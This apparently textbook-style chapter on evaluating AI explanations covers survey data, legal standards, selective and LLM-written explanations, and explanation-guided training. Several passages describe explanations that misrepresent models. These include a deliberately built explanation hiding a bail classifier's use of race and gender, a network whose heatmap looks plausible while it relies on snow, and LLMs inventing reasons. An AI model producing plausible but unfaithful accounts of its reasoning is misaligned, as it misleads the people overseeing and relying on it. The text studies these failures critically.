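A researcher who cannot test an explanation on the real task has to decide which qualities to check instead. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compiled twelve criteria and six contexts of use from the literature and asked participants to rate each criterion's importance in each context from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("very important").

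The 35 experts were recruited through a chain of invitations that began with 25 researchers in explainable AI and in human-computer interaction. Each considered one of five applications: personal investment, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting reoffending. Their ratings differed significantly by context but not by application.

| Context (experts' mean ratings) | Faithfulness | Stability | Completeness | Comprehensibility | Interactivity |
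|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the model | 4.61 | 4.27 | 3.67 | 3.94 | 3.33 |
| Assessing what it can do | 4.09 | 4.00 | 3.23 | 4.20 | 3.80 |
| Making a decision with it | 4.14 | 3.83 | 3.11 | 3.97 | 4.29 |
| Adjusting how it behaves | 4.26 | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.63 | 4.31 |
| Learning about the field | 4.20 | 4.17 | 4.00 | 4.14 | 3.86 |
| Auditing it | 4.54 | 3.83 | 4.37 | 3.49 | 3.89 |

Completeness varied most among these five. It matters to an auditor, who is responsible for the whole system, but much less to someone making one decision. Comprehensibility was most important for a quick assessment of what a model can do and least important for auditing. One expert explained that people adjusting a system have time to think. Liao and colleagues conclude that users can compromise on faithfulness in some contexts, but its average rating never fell below 4, so the ratings support only a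 small compromise.

The end users were the 32 online workers with investing experience who remained after Liao and colleagues excluded five for finishing in under ten minutes. They rated only the investment application, in every context except improving the model. Before the survey, they practised with explanations of film recommendations, choosing which of two explanations better showed each criterion. They had to get at least half of the twelve exercises right.

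Both groups ranked faithfulness first overall. Their next priorities were communicating the model's uncertainty and being open about the explanation's own limits, which Liao and colleagues call translucence. Researchers have largely neglected both, and Nauta and colleagues found only two papers that evaluated the uncertainty information in their explanations. Both groups ranked coherence with prior knowledge tenth of the twelve criteria, although researchers measure it more often than most of the others. These readers cared more about knowing when the model or the explanation might be wrong than about whether the explanation matched what they already believed.

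The groups differed most clearly over personalisation, meaning an explanation tailored to the reader's preferred style and level of detail. End users rated it higher than experts did, both for adjusting a system's behaviour (4.09 against 2.94) and for assessing what a model can do (4.28 against 3.63). Liao and colleagues also report that experts valued interactivity more for making decisions (4.29 against 3.81), and suggest that end users would rather receive the right explanation than have to ask for it. The evidence for a difference over interactivity is weaker, because the groups' overall ratings for it were almost identical (3.92 and 3.91) and a test of whether differences between the groups depended on the context found nothing significant.

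The samples were small, and the participants rated descriptions of qualities without using the explanations for any of the tasks. Few people would say truthfulness is unimportant when asked, even if they disregard it in practice. Liao and colleagues warn against relying on the exact numbers.

That warning matters for one use they propose, which is to multiply an explanation method's score on each criterion by that criterion's importance and add up the results. Suppose an auditor compares two methods on faithfulness and comprehensibility, using the experts' ratings as weights. A method that scores 0.3 for faithfulness and 1.0 for comprehensibility totals 4.85, while one that scores 0.9 and 0.2 totals 4.78. The auditor would choose the first method, even though it is mostly wrong about the model, because the weights are so similar that high comprehensibility can make up for low faithfulness.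 Requiring a minimum faithfulness score before comparing the methods on other criteria would prevent this.

### Faithful but useless

An explanation can be entirely faithful without being useful to its reader. For example, a bank could send a rejected applicant the formula that produced their score, including every weight. The formula is the model itself, so it is complete and accurate, but most applicants could not work out from it why the bank rejected them or what to do next.

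Van Fraassen's theory accounts for this. He argues that even an omniscient being would have no explanations unless it had particular interests. It would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but that information is not itself an answer. The formula also supplies information without answering a particular question. An engineer checking the arithmetic may find it highly relevant, but an applicant needs someone to pick out the part that answers their question, and leaving out the rest may make the explanation less faithful.

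NIST (2021) also treats the two requirements separately in its four principles for explainable AI. The "meaningful" principle requires that individual users can understand the explanations, and "explanation accuracy" requires that the explanations correctly reflect how the system produced its output. The formula satisfies the accuracy principle but, for most applicants, not the meaningful principle. The other two principles require a system to give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and to operate only within the conditions it was designed for and with sufficient confidence. In the draft version, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2020) wrote that no single explanation suits everyone, which implies that a system can be meaningful to one user and not to another.

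The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar position in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit as too poor. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet gave her information that was easy to read but, according to the Vienna court, apparently untrue. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score indicating very good credit, although the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford the contract.

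An expert appointed by the Vienna court recommended disclosing much more: the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The EU court first considered what "meaningful" means. It noted that the Dutch and Portuguese versions of the law use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish versions stress importance. The English and German words can suggest either that information is easy to understand or that it has value. The court treated these meanings as complementary. It held that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither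 a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to be faithful, and the rest of the standard requires it to be relevant and clear. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. Such a counterfactual explanation can be both short and true.

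However, the customer could not tell from a counterfactual alone whether it was true, and the expert's longer list was meant to let them check. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The same decision may therefore need both a short explanation that the customer can use and a full one that an official can check it against.

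## Selecting and rewriting explanations for a particular reader

A developer can make an explanation more relevant to a particular reader by selecting which parts to show or by rewriting them in terms that suit the reader. Suppose a model predicts that a woman is at high risk of diabetes, and SHAP gives her age a score of +0.20, her blood glucose +0.12 and her body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) +0.05. The developer could select only BMI to show her, because she can do something about it, and could rewrite "+0.05" as "your weight raised the estimate slightly".

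Selecting reasons can mislead even when every reason kept is true. A patient who sees only BMI will not learn that her age counted four times as much. Rewriting reasons can make them false, for example by saying that a factor raised the estimate when it lowered it, or by presenting a score as a medical cause.

### Greying out the words a reader would ignore

People who explain an event usually mention only a few of its causes. *Selective Explanations* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to make feature attributions similarly selective. People first say which features they consider relevant in a small sample of cases. A small second model learns from their answers to predict which features a reader would consider relevant in new cases, and the display makes the rest less prominent. The same method could instead select the features that people find surprising, for a developer looking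 for faults, or the ones that are easiest to change, for a rejected loan applicant.

Lai and colleagues ran two experiments in which a classifier helped participants judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They trained the classifier on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it was right about 85.2% of the time. LIME identified the ten most important words in each review, which were shown in blue if they counted towards a positive label and in red if towards a negative one, with darker shades for more important words.

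The first experiment had 118 participants. One group wrote down the words they would use to judge each of 10 reviews, while a second group agreed or disagreed with each of LIME's words for 10 reviews. For each person in these two groups, a logistic regression learned to predict which words that person would find relevant, and the display turned LIME's other words grey. A control group gave no input and saw LIME's original colours. Everyone then judged the same 20 new reviews, half of which the classifier got wrong.

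Selective explanations had no statistically significant effect on accuracy or over-reliance, and the group that wrote their own words did slightly worse than the others. Both groups that gave input found the task more mentally demanding, but rated the AI as more useful and felt they understood it better.

Lai and colleagues offer two reasons for the lack of improvement. First, participants' mistakes were concentrated in two of the 20 reviews, so the result depended heavily on those two. Second, the people who wrote down their own words supplied only about 11 different words each, mostly positive, while those who responded to LIME's words approved about 52. With so few words to learn from, the first group's models often greyed out useful words such as "best".

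The 161 participants in the second experiment gave no input. A single model selected which words to grey out, using the majority opinion of the people who had responded to LIME's words in the first experiment. Selection helped the participants who judged randomly drawn reviews.

| Randomly drawn reviews | Original explanations | Selective explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed the classifier when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 44.4% | 31.5% |
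| Followed the classifier when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The last row follows from the other two, because the classifier was again right about half the reviews. Nearly all the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. Perceived understanding rose again, but workload and perceived usefulness did not change, which suggests that the earlier changes in those two measures came from giving input.

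Among other participants, who judged the original 20 reviews, selection again made no significant difference to accuracy or over-reliance. The random reviews are the better test because they cover a wider range, but the evidence for the benefit comes from about 80 people doing one easy task. The benefit would also be smaller in ordinary use, where the classifier is wrong less often. If people followed its right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, selection would raise their accuracy from 88% to 91%.

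Selection probably helped because the classifier's mistakes were often based on words people thought irrelevant. In one case, it labelled an enthusiastic review of a singer negative, partly because of words such as "this" and "to". Among the randomly drawn reviews that the classifier got wrong, greying out such words raised the share of coloured words that supported the correct answer from 35.9% to 43.5%.

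Over-reliance fell when Lai and colleagues made the explanations more plausible, which complicates the warning from Jin and colleagues that choosing explanations for their plausibility will lead people to accept more wrong answers. Over-reliance may have fallen because each coloured word counts for one answer or the other, so the words that remain can point to a different answer from the classifier's. A heatmap that shows only which parts of an image a model relied on contains no evidence against the model's answer, so a more plausible heatmap is likelier to reassure a doctor.

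### Whether greyed-out reasons are still disclosed

Lai and colleagues greyed out the irrelevant words instead of hiding them, so that readers could still see which words had influenced the classifier. But grey doesn't show which answer a word supported, as the original colour did, or how much the word mattered, as the shade did. A reader of the singer's review could see that "this" had played some part, but not that it had counted towards the wrong answer. If the grey words together outweighed the coloured ones, the display would mislead readers about why the classifier gave its answer.

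Readers may also think grey means that a word hardly mattered to the classifier, when it means that people would not rely on the word themselves. Lai and colleagues suggest that readers could treat the grey words as a contrast between the classifier's reasoning and their own. But no group in the experiments saw explanations with the grey words hidden, so the results cannot show whether anyone used them. The improvement in perceived understanding doesn't show this either, because participants rated their own understanding, and a classifier may seem easier to understand when the display greys out the oddest words it relies on.

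If people marked muzzles and ears as relevant for the husky classifier, the display would play down the snow. If it greyed out the snow, a reader could see that every patch important to the model was grey, which would warn them that something was wrong. Hiding those patches would remove the warning. For uses such as debugging, where faithfulness is critical, Lai and colleagues recommend keeping the original explanation and adding a second kind of highlight to the relevant parts. This is more cluttered but leaves the whole attribution visible.

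### Writing for patients, clinicians and data scientists

Language models have made it easy to restate explanations, since a developer can give one a table of SHAP scores and ask for a paragraph. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) built a more controlled system called XstrAI. They tested it on two models that predict diabetes and stroke, with separate texts for patients, clinicians and data scientists.

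XstrAI writes three texts, each for a different reader, from the same fixed "explanation card", which contains the prediction, the patient's data, the SHAP scores and rules about what the texts may claim. For each text, one language model plans the order, tone and cautions, and another does the writing. A third checks the text against the card and can send it back up to twice. In one stroke case, the third model rejected a patient-facing text that listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive prediction, although both had pushed the prediction the other way.

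Musicco and colleagues measured how well the texts matched the card on the values of the features, the sign of each contribution (whether it raised or lowered the prediction) and the ranking of the features. They used a language model to extract this information from the texts, and the table gives the resulting scores. For comparison, the last row gives the scores when they simply told a language model to write for a patient, without a planner or reviewer.

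| Text | Values | Signs | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI, for clinicians | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| XstrAI, for data scientists | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| XstrAI, for patients | 0.000 | 0.698 | 0.789 |
| Single prompt, for patients | 0.782 | 0.992 | 0.961 |

XstrAI deliberately leaves raw values out of its texts for patients, which explains the zero. The low score for signs is more worrying. It may be partly due to vague sentences such as "your blood pressure played a part", which give no direction. But the texts produced by the single prompt for the same readers kept almost every sign intact, so writing for patients does not require losing them.

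The lower score for ranks is partly deliberate too. XstrAI's texts for patients moved features patients can act on, such as BMI, up by an average of 0.62 places and others, such as age, down by 0.31. The other two texts hardly changed the order. Putting BMI first may suit the patient's needs, but many readers will assume that the first factor mattered most. A sentence such as "Your age mattered most, but your weight is something you can change" would avoid this misunderstanding. Even so, emphasising BMI encourages the patient to conclude that losing weight would lower the risk. SHAP scores do not show this, and XstrAI's own rules forbid causal claims and lifestyle advice.

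Three language models then ranked XstrAI's texts against those from simpler systems. They placed XstrAI first for patients and clinicians but third for data scientists, behind two systems that used a single prompt. Their rankings agreed closely for patients and data scientists but not for clinicians, so XstrAI's lead for clinicians is less certain. The text they placed first for patients scored lowest of the 14 compared on both signs and ranks, according to the language model's extraction.

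Only 15 people rated the texts, five for each kind of reader, and the "patients" were lay people without medical or technical backgrounds. Clinicians gave their texts 4.3 out of 5 for usefulness and 4.1 for trust, while the lay readers gave theirs 3.5 and 3.0. Participants saw only XstrAI's texts, so the ratings do not show that people prefer them to anything else.

### Tailoring to a reader's profile

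Explanations can be tailored to more than a reader's occupation. In *Same Verdict, Different Readers*, Wen, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to rewrite explanations of fact-checking verdicts for readers described by their age, education, news habits and style of thinking. They used other language models instead of people to simulate these readers and choose between versions, and trained the rewriter on those choices.

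One of Wen and colleagues' examples concerns the claim that carbon dioxide is not a problem because plants can absorb it all. For two readers inclined to deliberate, the rewriter produced several paragraphs, including a warning that the evidence did not show how much the natural world could absorb. A reader inclined to trust intuition got two short sentences without the warning. Wen and colleagues require a rewrite to keep all "necessary qualifications", but whether this one was necessary is a matter of judgement. Such personalisation may remove caveats for the readers least likely to think of them on their own.

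Their results also show that a high preference rate does not guarantee high fidelity. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 beat the original explanations in 83% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the judge, but only 83.2% of them passed a fidelity check. The specially trained rewriter won 85% to 95% of comparisons, and 95.8% of its rewrites passed. But in a separate test of its training stages, the final stage raised the share of comparisons won from 82.7% to 89.8% and lowered the share of rewrites passing the check from 95.4% to 93.3%. A variant that learned only from each reader's top choice won 91.4% of comparisons, but just 88.3% of its rewrites passed. Wen and colleagues had removed every rewrite that failed the check from the training examples before the final stage, but this evidently did not prevent the drop in fidelity.

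It is also unclear whether people notice this tailoring. In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) generated explanations of work plans for human-robot teams, each written for AI experts, finance or administrative staff, or non-experts. Five computer scientists guessed the intended reader of each of 72 explanations. They were right in 49.8% of responses for a construction project and 62.4% for an agricultural one, against about 33% for random guessing. In the agricultural case, they recognised only 23.3% of the explanations meant for non-experts. Vázquez and colleagues suggest that technical terms such as "Pareto optimality" remained when the tone changed. The three language models that judged XstrAI matched every text to its reader, but their task was easier because they saw all three versions of each case together.

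In another study by Vázquez and colleagues, 32 people rated an explanation, chose a tone, format and level of detail, and rated a new version. For the construction project, AI experts raised 21 of their ratings and lowered 10, while non-experts raised 16 and lowered 13. The four finance and management experts raised three and lowered seven. The explanations also did not always have the intended style. Of the 19 people whose first explanation was supposed to be highly detailed, 12 described it as a summary.

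### Faithful to what?

Wen and colleagues count a rewrite as faithful if it keeps the verdict, makes only claims that the supplied evidence supports and does not overstate that evidence. This is a sensible standard for a fact-check, where readers mainly want to know whether the verdict is justified. But if an AI system produced the verdict, an explanation could meet this standard without describing how the system reached it.

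XstrAI's standard is closer to the model, but it still compares the text with SHAP scores rather than with the model's behaviour. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a similar system whose checker extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from a text and compares them with the SHAP table. If they all match, the checker reports that the text is "100% faithful to the SHAP table". The wording is exact, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the text is faithful to the model.

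The same gap affects comparisons of explanatory texts with the attributions they are based on. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for clinicians, reports that raw SHAP output scored 0.558 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, while texts written by a language model scored 0.807 and covered features that accounted for 94% of the total SHAP score. SHAP scored a perfect 1.000 on completeness, but its scores add up to the model's output by design, whether or not the right features receive credit.

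An attribution can be wrong about the direction of a feature's effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tested a linear classifier and found that SHAP scores were almost useless for determining direction. The classifier's own weights did much better, with a correlation of 0.410, so the information was available. A writer who copied every sign from the SHAP table would have passed a check like XstrAI's and still misinformed the reader. SHAP may do better on models that use a few medical measurements, but checking an explanation against the SHAP table cannot establish whether it does.

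### How errors at the two steps combine

A text can therefore go wrong because the attribution misreports the model or because the writer misreports the attribution. Let *a* be the probability that the attribution gives the right direction for a feature, and *n* the probability that the writer reports the attribution's direction correctly. If the two kinds of error are independent, the probability that the text is right about the model is

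*a·n + (1 − a)(1 − n)*

The second term covers cases where two errors cancel out.

| Attribution matches the model (*a*) | Text matches the attribution (*n*) | Text matches the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |

Checking a text against the attribution measures only the middle column. The last text would get a perfect score, even though it is no more accurate about the model than chance.

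The writer's errors are systematic, however. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, when explaining credit decisions, put the state of the applicant's checking account first regardless of its SHAP rank, apparently because of its prior assumptions about which factors matter. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support an unfavourable decision, some models made up a reason. Such errors make a text agree better with prior knowledge, so readers are unlikely to notice them. More expensive models made fewer mistakes.

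Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured errors at both steps, using a model that predicts whether people with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. Many patients have not had every test the model uses, so the system has to fill in the missing results, for example with average values. Kamalov took 307 people with complete records, hid the results of up to four tests (an MRI brain scan, an amyloid scan, a spinal fluid test and a genetic test), and calculated Shapley values for what remained. Because the real results were known, Kamalov could also check what the model would have predicted with them.

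Across five ways of handling missing data, the attributions gave between 12% and 23% of the credit to tests that the model had no results for. Kamalov treats this as unfaithful because a missing test contains no information about the patient. That is open to dispute, since the model may have used the value substituted for a missing result, and an attribution that credits this value could accurately describe the calculation. But a clinician who reads that the amyloid scan raised the risk will assume that the patient had the scan.

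Four language models then turned the attributions into 51,200 short reports for doctors. When the prompt didn't say which tests were missing, the three smaller models mentioned that a test was missing only 48% of the time. Naming the missing tests in the prompt raised this to 88%. It also reduced the share of claims that cited a missing test as evidence, from about 2% to 0.1%.

Errors in the attribution made errors in the text more likely. For the smaller models, the odds of citing a missing test as evidence doubled as the share of credit given to missing tests went from none to all. A more realistic increase of 20 percentage points would raise those odds by about 15% and make the odds of getting the direction right for a test the patient did have about 9% lower. The two kinds of error are therefore not independent in this system, so the formula above would not be exact for it.

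The largest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, shows why copying the attribution accurately is not enough. At least 99.9% of its statements about direction matched the attribution. But when it wrote freely about whether getting a missing test would change the prediction, it was right only 17% of the time, and only 6% when the prompt named the missing tests. It made few such statements under those conditions, but they matter to a doctor deciding which test to order. An attribution cannot show whether the test would change the prediction, because it describes a prediction made with a substitute value. Some reports nevertheless described an amyloid scan as unlikely to matter because its contribution was small. Restoring the real scan changed the predicted probability by at least 10 percentage points in 26% to 43% of cases, depending on how the system had filled in the missing value.

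Automatic checkers can also miss errors. A language model annotated a sample of 50 reports from the smaller models, and a doctor reviewed and confirmed the annotations. According to these annotations, 27 reports contained a wrong direction or a false statement about the patient, and Kamalov's rule-based checker had flagged none of them. A text that passes such a check may not even match the attribution.

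Checking claims against the model itself worked better for statements about missing tests. A program restored the real test result, compared each statement with the model's new prediction, and returned the false statements for correction. This raised accuracy to 69% for the smaller language models and 99.9% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But the check needs the missing result, which Kamalov had only because the study had hidden it. For a patient who has never had the test, a clinic could at most run the model on a range of plausible results and report how much the prediction varied.

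## Controllability, or what a user can change

Whoever builds an explanation system usually decides which reasons it shows and how it words them. A controllable explanation lets the user make some of these decisions. How this affects faithfulness depends on what the user controls.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan mainly because of the applicant's postcode, and the explanation correctly reports this. A loan officer who dislikes the explanation could respond in three ways.

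| What the officer controls | What the officer does | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The view | Asks how much the postcode mattered | The explanation can stay as accurate as before |
| The content | Tells the explanation system to leave out postcodes | The explanation no longer matches the model |
| The model | Gets a developer to retrain the model without postcodes | An explanation that leaves out postcodes can become true |

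Of the 361 papers that Nauta and colleagues reviewed, only two measured controllability quantitatively. Researchers more often argued that a controllable format improved their explanations, or just gave an example.

### Questioning a model in conversation

Conversational systems let users choose what an explanation shows them. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that answers typed questions about a classifier. A health worker might ask how lowering glucose by ten would change the predicted risk of diabetes for men over twenty. A language model translates the question into a command, written in a small query language, to select the men over twenty, lower their glucose by ten and run the classifier. Another program carries out the command and puts the results into a prewritten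 sentence. If the health worker then asks "What if you increased it instead?", the new command reuses the earlier selection.

TalkToModel's sentences are prewritten, so they cannot contain a made-up result, but the system can translate a question into the wrong command. The best translator produced exactly the right command for 76.8% of test questions about diabetes, 66.4% about reoffending and 63.5% about loans. A wrong command can give a correct answer to a different question, for example by reporting the result for all men instead of men over twenty. The sentences state which group the numbers describe, so an attentive user may notice the error.

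TalkToModel also chooses an attribution method for each case. It runs LIME with four different settings and a version of SHAP, slightly alters the features that each explanation ranks highest, and measures how much the prediction changes. It shows the user the explanation whose top features change the prediction most when altered, unless the user asks for a particular method. A user who tries one method after another until the expected feature ranks first is selecting the explanation's content as well as its presentation.

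Even when every answer is accurate, the user's questions determine which facts the user learns. A loan officer who asks only about income will not learn whether the applicant's postcode affected the decision.

TalkToModel's fixed query language also makes it rigid. *SimXAI* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces TalkToModel's translator and prewritten sentences with a single language model, which chooses an explanation tool, runs it and writes the answer. Users can more easily ask questions that depend on earlier parts of the conversation, but the answers can now misreport what the tool returned. Nguyen and colleagues found that 93.6% of answers kept to the tool's output in conversations about a sentiment classifier, and 91.5% did in conversations about a model that predicts heart rate. The rest left out or added something that mattered.

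Nguyen and colleagues point out that this check does not test whether the tool's output is faithful to the explained model. Checking a rewritten explanation against a table of SHAP scores has the same limitation. The language model can also answer from its own knowledge and the conversation so far, without running a tool. That is fine if the user asks what BMI means, but if the user asks why the explained model refused a loan, an answer from general knowledge would only be a guess.

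In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) never show the language model the tools' results, so it cannot misreport them. The model chooses which tools to run and writes a sentence about what it is going to do, and a prewritten template then displays the output. Their main aim was to keep patients' data away from outside companies. But the model also cannot use earlier results when the user asks a follow-up question.

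### Choosing the features in an explanation

A user may want to choose which features an explanation discusses. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents MUSE, a system that allows this within limits. Suppose a doctor wants to know how a model that predicts depression treats patients with different smoking and exercise habits. MUSE produces a surrogate model made of nested if-then rules. The outer conditions divide patients into groups, such as smokers who do not exercise, and the inner rules give the prediction for different patients within each group. The doctor can choose the features that define the groups.

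MUSE searches for the set of rules, *R*, with the highest total score:

*score = λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + λ₃f₃(R) + λ₄f₄(R) + λ₅f₅(R)*

The first four terms reward rules that have few conditions, use different features for the groups and the inner rules, rarely overlap and cover many patients. The fifth rewards fidelity, which here means giving patients the same label as the explained model. Each *λ* is a weight. Lakkaraju and colleagues also limited the explanation in their experiments to 20 rules and five groups so that people could read it.

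The doctor's choice restricts only the outer conditions, and the inner rules can still use any feature, so a doctor who asks about smoking may learn that the model also relies on age. This makes the customization fairly safe, though it might still reduce fidelity. Restricting the groups can't raise the best possible total score, because every explanation that meets the restriction was already available. But fidelity is only one of the five terms in that score, so it could go up or down.

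Lakkaraju and colleagues tested customization by picking features at random to stand in for a user's requests. At the same fidelity, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than one adapted rival method and 38% fewer than another. This comparison does not measure how much fidelity is lost when a user chooses the features.

A more serious problem arises when two features usually occur together. If nearly all the smokers in the data also drink heavily, a rule based on smoking will give nearly every patient the same label as a rule based on drinking. The user can then choose either feature for the explanation, and its fidelity score will stay high.

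Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) deliberately exploited this in *How do I fool you?*. They asked law students which features a model for bail decisions should and should not use, and built a classifier that relied on race and gender, which the students had rejected. The original MUSE lets users choose how to group the cases. Lakkaraju and Bastani changed it so that users' preferences also determined the reasons it gave. The altered version left the rejected features out of both the outer conditions and the inner rules, and favoured the features the students wanted. Its explanation matched nearly all the classifier's outputs but gave false reasons for them, and it made people far more willing to trust the classifier.

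### Scoring an explanation by how it responds to feedback

The two measures of controllability that Nauta and colleagues found do not distinguish between these kinds of control. One is how much an explanation improves after feedback. Researchers let users comment on a written explanation, revise it over several rounds and measure the accuracy of the new version. Since accuracy here usually means overlap with a reference text, Nauta and colleagues also list this as a measure of agreement with prior knowledge.

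The other measure is the share of a user's requests that the explanation meets, where each request is to include a concept or remove one. It can also be calculated from existing records of users' interests, without collecting new feedback.

Both scores can rise while faithfulness falls. Suppose the bank's model adds up contributions from different features. For one refused applicant, the postcode contributed 4 points towards refusal, income contributed 1 and the other features contributed nothing. The loan officer asks the explanation system to show income and job history and to leave out the postcode. The reference explanation, which another officer wrote, also cites income and job history.

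| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons shown | Postcode, income | Job history, income |
| Requests met | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Reference reasons included | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Shown reasons that the model used | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Points towards refusal that the shown reasons account for | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The explanation now scores perfectly on both measures of controllability, but it cites a reason that the model did not use and omits the one that mattered most. The right response would be to tell the officer that the system can't remove the postcode from the explanation because the model relied on it, but that response would score worse on both measures.

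Feedback is less of a problem in a recommender system, where the user knows more than the model about what they like. *Interacting with Explanations through Critiquing* (2020) describes a recommender whose users can change its suggestions by criticising its explanations. If it recommends a hotel for the pool, a guest who never swims can object to that reason and get another suggestion. *Towards Explainable Conversational Recommendation* reports that a system using feedback gave more accurate recommendations, as well as explanations that fitted users' interests. Because the user's comment can change the model's output as well as the explanation, the reason the user asks for may become the model's real reason. A researcher would still need to test whether it has. For example, if the new explanation cites a hotel's restaurant, the researcher could remove the restaurant from the hotel's description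 and see whether the recommendation changes.

### Correcting the model's reasons

Users can also treat an unwelcome explanation as a sign that the model needs fixing. Todd Kulesza and colleagues called this explanatory debugging in 2015. A program shows the user why it made a prediction, and the user corrects the reasons, not just the answer. Explanatory interactive learning develops the same idea for models that people correct during training.

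Explanation-guided learning turns the correction into part of the training objective. People mark the evidence that the model should use, and training then tries to minimise

*total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss*

The prediction loss is high when the model's answers are wrong. In the classic version, the explanation loss is high when the model's explanation differs from what people marked, and *λ* sets the weight of this loss. Training this way is meant to make the model "right for the right reasons", but the formula rewards an explanation that matches what people marked, regardless of what the model relies on. Suppose *λ* is 0.5 and training could produce any of three networks for telling wolves from huskies.

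| Network relies on | Heatmap highlights | Prediction loss | Explanation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Animal | Animal | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Snow | Animal | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

The explanation loss is lower for the network that relies on the animal than for the one whose heatmap shows that it relies on snow, but it is lowest for the network with the misleading heatmap.

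Such a network is possible because many heatmaps use the gradient, which measures the effect of tiny changes to the picture. Suppose a network adds 10 to its score for "wolf" whenever more than half the picture is white. If snow covers well over half the picture, making one white pixel slightly darker has no effect, so the gradient there is zero and the heatmap does not show the snow. But replacing all the snow with grass would remove the 10 points.

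### What happens when training targets the explanation

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested whether explanation-guided learning changes a model or only its explanations. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and trained networks to name the item of clothing. In each set of pictures, they planted one misleading clue, or shortcut: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole picture. The clue matched the correct answer in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. Because they had made the pictures, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the clothing.

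They compared four additions to ordinary training.

| Objective | What it adds to training |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Copies that show only the clothing on a plain background, which the network must still label correctly |
| Uncertainty | Copies with the clothing covered up, for which the network should consider every label equally likely |
| Invariance | A penalty for heatmap scores outside the clothing |
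| Alignment | A penalty for differences between the heatmap and the shape of the clothing |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty use people's marks to change the pictures, while Invariance and Alignment use them to change the explanation. Sufficiency would mean training the husky classifier on cut-out animals, and Alignment would mean penalising it for heatmaps that highlight snow. Dembinsky and colleagues also tried all four together. Their main results are for ResNet18, a standard image network that they trained from scratch. A second type of network gave broadly similar results.

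**Robustness.** Dembinsky and colleagues first measured accuracy on new pictures in which the clue was random, so that relying on it no longer helped. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while Invariance and Alignment raised it by at most 1.6. These figures are somewhat inflated because Dembinsky and colleagues chose the value of *λ* that did best on this same test. Sufficiency worked best against the coloured square and against backgrounds that strongly predicted the answer. It helped less against the tint, because cutting out the clothing does not remove its tint. When the training pictures contained no misleading clue, none of the objectives helped noticeably.

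**Shortcut use.** Better accuracy does not prove that a network has stopped using the shortcut, so Dembinsky and colleagues showed the networks pictures that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut, and subtracted accuracy on the shortcut from accuracy on the clothing. For example, a network that correctly labels 50% of the pictures with only clothing and 80% of those with only a coloured square scores −30 points, which means that it does better with the shortcut than with the object it is supposed to recognise. Sufficiency raised this score most reliably, again mainly for squares and strongly predictive backgrounds. Invariance and Alignment had smaller and less regular effects.

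**Plausibility.** The order reversed when Dembinsky and colleagues measured the share of each heatmap's total score that fell on the clothing. Invariance and Alignment raised this share by up to 14 percentage points on average, and Sufficiency raised it less. Training had used a simple gradient heatmap, and the gain carried over to other gradient methods but only weakly to LIME, SHAP and a method that covers up parts of the picture. If the networks had fully switched to relying on the clothing, we would expect these methods to reflect it too. The weak carry-over suggests that training partly fitted the networks to one kind of heatmap.

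**Fidelity.** Dembinsky and colleagues tested the heatmaps' faithfulness with a variant of the deletion test. They compared how quickly the network's answer changed when they altered the highest-scoring pixels first with how quickly it changed when they altered the lowest-scoring pixels first. No objective consistently improved fidelity by this measure. When the background matched the answer in 95% of the pictures, Sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods.

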